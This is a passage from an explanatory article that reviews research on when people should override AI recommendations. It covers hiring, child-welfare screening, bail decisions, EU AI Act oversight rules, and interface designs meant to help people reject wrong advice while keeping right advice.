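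Pay doesn't explain the pattern either. The loan specialists earned 10 cents per correct decision, and the fact-checkers earned 35 cents plus a better chance in the lottery. If the recruiters' bonus rose evenly with accuracy, they earned about 62 cents. They had the strongest incentive to be careful, yet their effort depended most on which AI they had. But none of these experiments varied the pay, and the recruiters were used to earning more per hour.

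The kind of task may matter more in real workplaces than in these three experiments, where the recruiters, loan specialists and fact-checkers each had a single job and no interruptions. In the 1993 flight simulations, people missed the automated system's failures only when they had other work to do at the same time.

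## What is it worth to be free to disregard the advice?

Advice that costs nothing, and that a person is free to ignore, should never make that person's decisions worse on average. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. Without advice, an ideal decision-maker picks the action with the best expected result. With advice, they could still pick that action whatever the advice turned out to be, and would do as well as before. They switch only when the advice makes another action look better, so on average they can only gain:

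average over all possible advice of (best expected result given that advice) ≥ best expected result without advice

Suppose that 60 of every 100 loan applicants would repay, and a loan officer who knows nothing else about them approves everyone, making 60 correct decisions. Now suppose an AI correctly classifies 80% of the applicants who would repay and 80% of those who would not. Following the AI gives 80 correct decisions, so the officer follows it.

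If the AI classifies only 55% of each group correctly, it recommends rejecting 49 applicants, 27 of whom would repay. An officer who approves them anyway still makes 60 correct decisions, while one who had to obey the AI would make only 55. The freedom to disregard the weak AI's advice is therefore worth five correct decisions per hundred, but with the strong AI it is worth nothing unless the officer knows something the AI doesn't.

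In the early 1950s, David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every ideal decision-maker, whatever their goals. The condition is that the second source is a blurred version of the first, meaning the first with noise added or detail removed. An ideal loan specialist therefore could not gain from seeing "above 50%" instead of the exact percentage. The real specialists did gain, which is evidence that they were weighting the percentage wrongly. Under Blackwell's result, a less accurate AI could still be better if it is right about different cases, because it isn't a blurred version of the more accurate one.

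When advice does harm, at least one of the proof's conditions has failed. The person may give the advice the wrong weight, as people do when they count the same evidence twice. Or the harm may fall on someone else. In the models of effort crowd-out, a recruiter who stops checking because the AI is good is better off, but the employer bears the extra mistakes. The proof also assumes that advice doesn't change the consequences for the person deciding. That assumption fails if officials face blame for a bad outcome only when they have overridden the AI. People may also be unable to ignore advice even when they are allowed to. The estate agents who were swayed by manipulated asking prices largely denied that the prices had influenced them.

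### The override rule

For yes/no decisions, overrides raise accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases, because each override of wrong advice adds a correct decision and each override of right advice removes one. The AI was wrong in 75% of the cases Ana overrode and 20% of the cases Ben overrode, so overriding raised Ana's accuracy and lowered Ben's.

This is a demanding standard when the AI is good, because right recommendations greatly outnumber wrong ones. If the AI is right with probability *a*, overrides help only when:

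share of wrong advice overridden ÷ share of right advice overridden > a ÷ (1 − a)

| AI-alone accuracy | A person must be this many times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 85% | 5.7 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

The recruiters with the 85% AI had a ratio of only about 2.4, by the earlier estimates. The same skill at spotting mistakes can therefore improve a weak AI's results but worsen a strong AI's.

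The 50% threshold applies when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose failing to investigate a child in danger is nine times as bad as a needless investigation. An official should then override advice not to investigate whenever the advice has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, but override advice to investigate only when that chance is above 90%. Overrides can be sensible under this rule and still reduce the number of correct decisions. If there are more than two possible answers, the person also has to find the right alternative.

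### Managers who hired against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The exact job is confidential, but it resembles data entry, exam marking or call-centre work. An algorithm rated applicants green, yellow or red by comparing their answers to an online questionnaire with the answers that had predicted success among earlier workers. Managers saw the colour but could hire whomever they liked.

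The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while passing over a green one, or a red applicant while passing over either. They then divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible, given the applicants and the number of vacancies. This rate averaged 22%.

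Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. Among 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays 6% to 7% shorter, even after adjusting for location and the mix of applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew better than the test, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer.

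The data don't record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because green applicants turned down offers. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely. They also compared applicants hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the same manager passed over at first and hired in a later month. Once hired, green applicants who had been passed over for red ones stayed about 14% longer than the red ones. Those passed over for yellow ones stayed about 4% longer than the yellow ones, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on.

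Managers do not seem to have been giving up some loyalty to get faster workers. The firms measured output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and the managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people.

These results don't show that every exception was a mistake or that managers should make none. The study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, and a manager who makes few may choose them well. The managers also didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which of their hunches were wrong.

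### Child-welfare staff with faulty scores

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to test whether people notice wrong advice in real work. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a call, meaning send someone to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score of 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory screen-in" label, but staff could still screen them out with a supervisor's approval.

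For part of this period, the system wrongly read some records as zero, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. Most errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did.

Staff screened in 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled that way by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The investigators who then visited the families agreed with them, opening a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

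Among the cases that should have had the mandatory label, staff screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This suggests the score hardly affected decisions about these families. Yet the screen-in rate for this group rose from 58% to 71% when the tool was introduced. The tool may have led staff to consult the records more, but the study's data can't show whether it did.

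De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff who were free to override the tool reduced the harm from its errors. The evidence supports this for the faulty scores. It doesn't show whether overrides were good overall, because staff also screened out many cases that were correctly labelled mandatory, and nobody investigated those. Staff still investigated most of the cases that were labelled mandatory by mistake, though some of these may have deserved investigation for reasons the tool didn't consider.

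### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether overrides helped overall. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants it recommended for release and releasing 54% of those it recommended for detention.

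A judge might override the algorithm out of leniency rather than disagreement about who is risky, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the results with those of releasing the 80% whom the algorithm scored as safest. The judge's overrides count as skilled only if fewer of the people released miss court or are arrested than under the algorithm's choices.

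Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the outcomes of their cases show roughly how that whole group would behave. The researchers extrapolated from these cases to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had decided.

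The judges' overrides increased the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

A court that wanted to let only the skilled judges override the algorithm would have trouble identifying them. The skilled judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, for similar defendants. Their only notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The data included an average of about 600 cases per judge, which was generally too few to tell reliably whether a particular judge was skilled.

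### Why did some overrides help?

People can improve on an AI's recommendations if they have relevant information that it lacks. Economists call this private information, and it is the leading explanation for the good overrides in these studies. The hotline staff had heard the call and could open the original records, which were still correct when the tool misread them.

Angelova and colleagues found signs of the same thing among the best judges. They built a second algorithm to predict judges' release decisions from the facts that the judges and the original algorithm shared. The skilled judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, so these judges must have been adding something useful that the second algorithm lacked. The less skilled judges' decisions were worse than the predicted ones, which suggests that what they added was mostly noise.

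In a survey, the skilled judges said they weighed defendants' mental health, drug use and finances more heavily when setting bail, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

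Having private information is not enough, then. The hiring managers had interviews and CVs, and those who most often overrode the test with their own judgement made worse hires. An interview can give a manager a strong impression that predicts little about how long someone will stay.

The kind of error probably matters too. Hotline staff could check a family's history and find that the score had missed it. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will appear in court next month, and a forecast that proves wrong may have been the best one possible. People should find it easier to catch an AI's mistakes about facts than about the future, which would explain the difference between the hotline and the courts even if staff and judges were equally skilled.

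People also override or follow advice for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models workers who want to look skilled. A worker who never overrides the algorithm may find it hard to justify keeping the job, so less skilled workers sometimes override it even when their own information is worse. Fear of blame can instead lead people to follow advice. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases where judges did and didn't receive recommendations. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because judges who follow a recommendation are less open to blame if the defendant reoffends.

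Greater public scrutiny doesn't seem to make judges better at choosing when to override recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.

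### When a person with the final say beats the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The results below are in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared.

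| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to the value of having the final say. Combining people and AI usually beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

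One of the experiments used the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The override rule may be a second reason, since it sets a higher standard for people who work with a better AI.

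Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average, and neither did the type of participant. But the effects varied greatly between experiments, so some designs may work well while others do harm. Combining people and AI worked better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, than when it was to choose between fixed options.

These experiments all predate the AI systems of the past three years. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so the bottom row of the first table probably describes a larger share of work today than it did in the experiments.

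The Max Planck Society's more recent *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made for more than 2,100 written cases. Combining diagnoses from several people and several models was more accurate than using people alone or AI alone, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes, which tended to cancel out. This result is encouraging, but it didn't depend on anyone's freedom to override the AI, because people gave their own diagnoses rather than deciding whether to accept the AI's.

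### A little freedom makes people use the advice

The freedom to overrule an AI can be valuable even if people use it badly, because they may refuse to use the AI without it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how well school students had done in a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could rely on a statistical model or on their own forecasts. They knew that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned more for accurate forecasts.

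In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they would have to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose it. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47% chose a model they couldn't change, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by either ten or five percentiles and 68% when they could adjust it by only two, so the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In both experiments, people who had the option to adjust the model made more accurate forecasts on average, because more of them used it.

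A third experiment tested whether people would stay with the model after seeing its mistakes. They made ten forecasts, learned how accurate these had been, and then chose a method for ten more. The average errors in the second round, by the method people chose, were:

| Method | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
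| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

People chose their method, so the differences in the table partly reflect who chose each one. But the experimenters randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or unlimited adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better overall. In the first round, people were also no less satisfied with limited adjustment than with unlimited. People who could adjust the model in the first round later had more confidence in it relative to themselves, and were more likely to choose to leave it unchanged (30%, compared with 12% of those who could not adjust it).

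*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that being able to adjust a forecast gives people a sense of control and ownership of the result. This benefit is different from catching errors, since an adjustment of two percentiles can't correct a forecast that is wrong by 17. Similarly, a hotline worker who could move a risk score by only one or two points could not have corrected the faulty scores. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may reduce accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks. Their participants had no such information, since they were given the same nine facts that the model used.

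### Skill and time

The freedom to override an AI is worth little to someone who can no longer do the task without it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. Endoscopists use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it.

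In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without the AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers suspect that regular use of the AI made doctors less attentive or less practised when it was off.

The study wasn't a randomized trial, so the patients examined without AI may have differed before and after, or the doctors may have been busier afterwards. It also covers only a few months. But if the explanation is right, any system that relies on people overriding the AI has a problem, because using the AI gradually weakens the judgement they need to correct it.

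De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people trained with the tool from the start would notice its errors as well as the hotline's existing staff, who had learned to read the records before the tool existed. If not, a county could lose this protection as its staff retired and were replaced, even if the software and the rules stayed the same.

Time matters for the same reason. Hotline staff had time to look through the records. The bail judges usually decided from a short report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes and included almost no questions. They were free to disregard the algorithm for any reason, but had little opportunity to find out when they should.

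### The right to override in EU law

The European Union's AI Act makes the freedom to disregard AI a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which include those used in recruitment and credit scoring. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Overseers must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

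These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies need were not ready. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the EU Council gave the changes final approval in June. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

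Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether this kind of oversight prevents discrimination. In their experiment, 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some had an AI that discriminated, and others had one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

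The professionals' decisions were less biased by gender when the AI was fair, but their own prejudices still had an effect. The freedom to override the AI was meant to let people correct biased recommendations, but it also let them reject fair ones. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override.

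## Which designs help people reject only the wrong advice?

Most designs that lead people to reject more wrong AI recommendations also lead them to reject more right ones. The exceptions tend to make a recommendation easier to check, or to combine the AI's answer with people's own answers so that nobody has to judge the AI.

Judging a design therefore requires measuring how much it changes people's acceptance of both wrong and right advice. Suppose an AI that gives yes/no recommendations is right 85% of the time, and a new screen makes people ten percentage points less likely to accept a wrong recommendation. That adds 1.5 correct decisions per hundred cases. The gain disappears if the screen also makes people about two points less likely to accept a right recommendation. With a 95% accurate AI, a drop of about half a point in acceptance of right recommendations would cancel the gain.

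### Answering first, or waiting

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt quick acceptance of advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them in an experiment with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified this ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some people had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. People in the comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

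When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs cut the share of people who chose its ingredient from 64% to 48% and raised the share who chose the right one from 8% to 27%. People without AI still did much better on the same meals, with 49% choosing the right ingredient.

The paper doesn't report how often people chose correctly when the AI was right, but its averages allow an estimate. Across all meals, people chose the right ingredient 56% of the time without the forcing designs and 57% with them. Their success on the meals the AI got right must therefore have fallen, from about 72% to about 67%. Right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so this loss cancelled most of the gain on the meals the AI got wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing designs reduce reliance on right predictions.

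The benefit was clearest among people who enjoy demanding mental work. With the forcing designs, they accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 57% of the time instead of 77%. Among the others, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, though that drop could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which would make it hard to get users to accept these designs.

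Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Timing did matter in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), in which sleep specialists counted brief arousals in recordings of people asleep. Some had the AI's help from the start, and others used it only to check their finished work. Using it as a later check reduced their undercounting by about 24 percentage points. That figure measures overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how they treated right and wrong suggestions separately. Most of them preferred to have the AI from the start because they thought it made them faster and more confident. They were right that a later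 check is slower, since it saves no time on work that is already finished.

### Letting a second person settle disagreements

Once people have answered for themselves, an organisation doesn't have to show them the AI's answer at all. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI judge the same case separately.
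2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, decides.

For yes/no questions, this amounts to a majority vote between two people and an AI, except that the second person votes only when needed.

Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets, which contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. To simulate the procedure, the researchers took the answers of people who had worked without AI, formed every possible pair for each case, and calculated how often the procedure would have been right.

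It beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.3. The gain over receiving advice was largest for people who did poorly on their own, at 8 points, compared with 1.9 points for the most skilled.

The gain came entirely from cases the AI got right. On those, the procedure was correct about 10 points more often than people who received advice. When the AI was wrong, it was correct about 12 points less often. The reason lies in how each arrangement settles disagreements:

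| When the first person and the AI disagree | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Correct if the first person sees the advice and decides | 34% | 80% |
| Correct if a second person decides | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer. This helped when the AI was wrong, because they already had the right answer. The second person had to find it from scratch, on a case that had already misled the AI, and did so less than half the time. But keeping their own answer also meant that people rejected two-thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them. Per hundred cases, replacing them with a second person gains about eight correct decisions when the AI is right (first column) and loses about four when it is wrong (second column).

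The procedure therefore increases acceptance of both right and wrong advice, rather than helping people reject only the wrong advice. It improved decisions because the AI was right 77% of the time. It would make them worse if the AI were wrong more often than right.

It does, however, remove the problem that a better AI might make people careless. Suppose each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. The formula that Berger and colleagues give then simplifies to:

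accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)a

The procedure's accuracy always rises with *a*. Unaided recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment were right 72.3% of the time, so the formula gives 82% with the 75% accurate AI and 86% with the 85% accurate one. Recruiters who received advice from those AIs were right about 75% and 74% of the time, respectively. The formula overstates the procedure's accuracy here, because the AI's mistakes were on close calls, which people probably found difficult too. With recruiters like these, the formula implies that the AI alone would do better than the procedure once it was more than about 87% accurate.

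The main drawback is that the procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues suggest having junior staff do the first reading and senior staff see only the disputed cases. Pairing low performers with a highly skilled second reader raised accuracy by 17 points compared with giving the low performers advice. The procedure also needs people who are reasonably good at the task. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people working alone could identify only 51% of the time.

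A live trial could turn out differently. First readers who know that a colleague will settle any disagreement might take less care, and second readers would know that every case they receive is disputed.

### Saying nothing

An AI can also protect people from its likely mistakes by giving no advice when it is unsure. Whether this works depends partly on how people respond to an adviser that is sometimes silent. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people, who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, they gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer.

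The AI advised half of the participants on every decision. The other half read that it would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Everyone then received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured whether they accepted it.

| Accepted the advice on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes silent |
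|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

Self-rated experts became more willing to take advice, while the drop among the others could be chance. The silence seems to have kept the experts' interest from declining rather than increased it. When their first answer was wrong, experts in both groups at first accepted about six in ten recommendations. After the first silence, or the equivalent point in the other group, they accepted 67% from the sometimes silent AI and 41% from the one that always advised. Experts with the sometimes silent AI also found it less tiring to weigh its advice against their own opinions.

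These figures cover only correct advice, because the AI never recommended a bad option. It also withheld advice at random, although participants had read otherwise. So the experiment shows that withholding some advice can make some people more receptive to the rest, but not that it makes them better at rejecting mistakes. An AI that withheld advice when its confidence was low would give fewer wrong recommendations, so the experts' greater willingness to accept the rest would do less harm. For people who accept nearly everything, getting fewer wrong recommendations would be the main benefit.

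An AI can also stay quiet because the person doesn't need help. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) simulated a user who gradually stops listening to an AI that repeats what they already know. The user made the right decision 91% of the time when the AI stayed quiet on familiar cases, 85% when it always gave advice, and 77% with no AI. No people took part, and the simulated AI was always right. The result also depended on the user being nearly perfect on familiar cases. When the user got only 80% of them right, it was best for the AI to advise every time.

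*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes combining these reasons. Its system estimates how confident the person is and how likely they are to accept a recommendation that contradicts their own judgment, and uses both to calculate the expected loss from showing it. A recommendation that is probably right may still be worth withholding if the person will only waste time rejecting it.

### Warnings and stated confidence

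Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured how three changes to a chatbot's text affected people's acceptance of right and wrong advice. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered, saw GPT-4o's advice and then answered again. The researchers made the logic advice right half the time.

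One group saw a standard reminder to verify the information. Another saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had generated with low confidence. A third saw the reasoning without the final answer, which participants had to work out themselves. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

| Version of the advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
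|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% |

Only the reminder, the simplest of the three, moved both rates in the right direction. The rise in acceptance of right advice could be due to chance, but the ratio between the two rates showed a statistically significant improvement, though only barely (p = 0.04). The ratio did not improve significantly for the jars. Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing a message that appears every time.

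The other two changes made people more sceptical of all the AI's advice. If the estimates in the table are accurate, highlighting would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was right in more than about 56% of disagreements, as a good AI usually is. None of the changes significantly improved people's final accuracy.

Highlighting may have failed because a model's uncertainty about a word can differ from its uncertainty about the answer. For example, a chatbot may give two synonyms similar probabilities in a correct sentence, yet give every word of a false sentence a high probability. Plain statements of doubt sometimes work better. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people are less likely to accept a wrong answer when it begins with words such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depends on the phrasing.

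Showing an AI's confidence can help people separate right advice from wrong only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Even then, good estimates may not be enough, because the fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had well-calibrated estimates and still gave the confident ones too little weight.

### Explanations

Explanations give people something to check, but they can also make wrong answers more persuasive. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while links to sources encouraged people to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people estimated house prices. Those who saw a standard explanation, which showed how much each feature had contributed to the AI's estimate, ended up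 closer to that estimate, while those who saw no explanation stayed closer to their own first guess.

One likely reason for the mixed results is that checking the AI's answer takes more work in some tasks than in others. Across five experiments with 731 people, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

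Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found the same kind of contrast between two tasks. In one, people looked at a grid of abstract shapes and chose the missing piece. In the other, they answered LSAT logic questions. The AI was right on 60% of the problems in both, and different groups of 20 people saw different additions to its answer. These are the results for the logic questions:

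| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

"Corrected" means the person rejected the wrong answer and also found the right one, which is harder than just rejecting it. ChatGPT's explanations improved both numbers by a wide margin, and the people who read them were the only group to beat the AI's 60%. They still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

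The explanations did not help with the shape puzzles. People who read them corrected 16% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities, but they accepted more of its correct advice (84% compared with 76%). Neither difference was statistically significant, and accuracy was similar in every group that had the AI's answer. In a separate study of 27 people, seeing the AI's answer to a shape puzzle raised accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation made people more confident but no more accurate.

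The difference may arise because readers of a logical argument can find the step that doesn't follow. A verbal description of a pattern of shapes is harder to compare with the picture, and someone who can do that has nearly solved the puzzle. The groups were small and each person answered only ten questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the effect on the logic questions was large, which suggests that a written argument helps when people can follow it.

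Cutting an explanation short to make people think doesn't seem to work better than giving the full explanation. *AI Watchdog* reports that partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but less than complete solutions did.

### Paying people to think

Paying for correct answers gives people little reason to check a good AI, because checking rarely changes the answer. An employer could instead pay extra for solving a case independently. *When Thinking Pays Off* tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could accept the answer or identify the object themselves.

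A third of the participants earned 6 pence per correct answer. Another third earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence for each photograph they solved correctly themselves. The rest earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence available only when the AI's confidence was low. The photographs were chosen to include some on which earlier volunteers had done better than the AI, some on which they had done worse, and some on which they had done about equally well.

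| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer where the AI was better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accepted the AI's answer where people were better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Correct where the AI was better | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| Correct where people were better | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

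The first two rows of the table roughly show how often people accepted right and wrong advice. Both bonuses cut acceptance most where the AI was better, which is the opposite of what an employer would want. But people became no less accurate on those photographs, because many only pretended to solve them. They collected the bonus by choosing to answer independently and then selecting the AI's answer from the list of options. People answered this way on 45% of photographs with the fixed bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with no bonus.

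The targeted bonus did best overall, and its advantage was largest where people were better than the AI, as it should be. But the evidence is weaker than the paper's p-values suggest. The overall gain of one percentage point is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the gain of seven points where people were better is a quarter of a standard deviation. An ordinary comparison between two groups of 60 people could not distinguish either gain from chance. The changes in acceptance and copying are much larger and are not in doubt.

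People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives about 15 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16 for people with no bonus and 17 for those with the fixed one. A targeted bonus might suit work where each mistake has serious consequences, but not work where the aim is to get through as many cases as possible.

### Planted errors

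Airports keep screeners alert with software that occasionally inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then reveals that it was a test. Real weapons are so rare that a screener might otherwise go months without finding one.

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards.

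That follow-up also found that rarity changes how readily people report a target but not how well they tell targets from clutter. When targets are common, people miss fewer of them but raise more false alarms. If the same is true of AI advice, planting wrong recommendations would lead people to reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. That can be worthwhile at an airport, where a false alarm means opening a bag and a miss could let a bomb onto a plane. It is less worthwhile when both mistakes are equally bad.

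Planted errors would at least restore the incentive to check. If an AI is wrong once in 50 cases, a person who checks everything finds one mistake per 50 checks. Planting one more error for every 50 cases doubles that rate, and the employer can pay a bonus for catching them. Unlike making the AI less accurate, this needn't lead to more wrong decisions, provided the software reveals each planted error before anyone acts on it.

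The closest test with automated advice is a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. They trained 24 people to run a simulated life-support system for a space cabin with an aid that diagnosed faults. People who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, although still not completely. The experiment measured how thoroughly people checked diagnoses and whether they accepted wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether they also rejected more correct ones.

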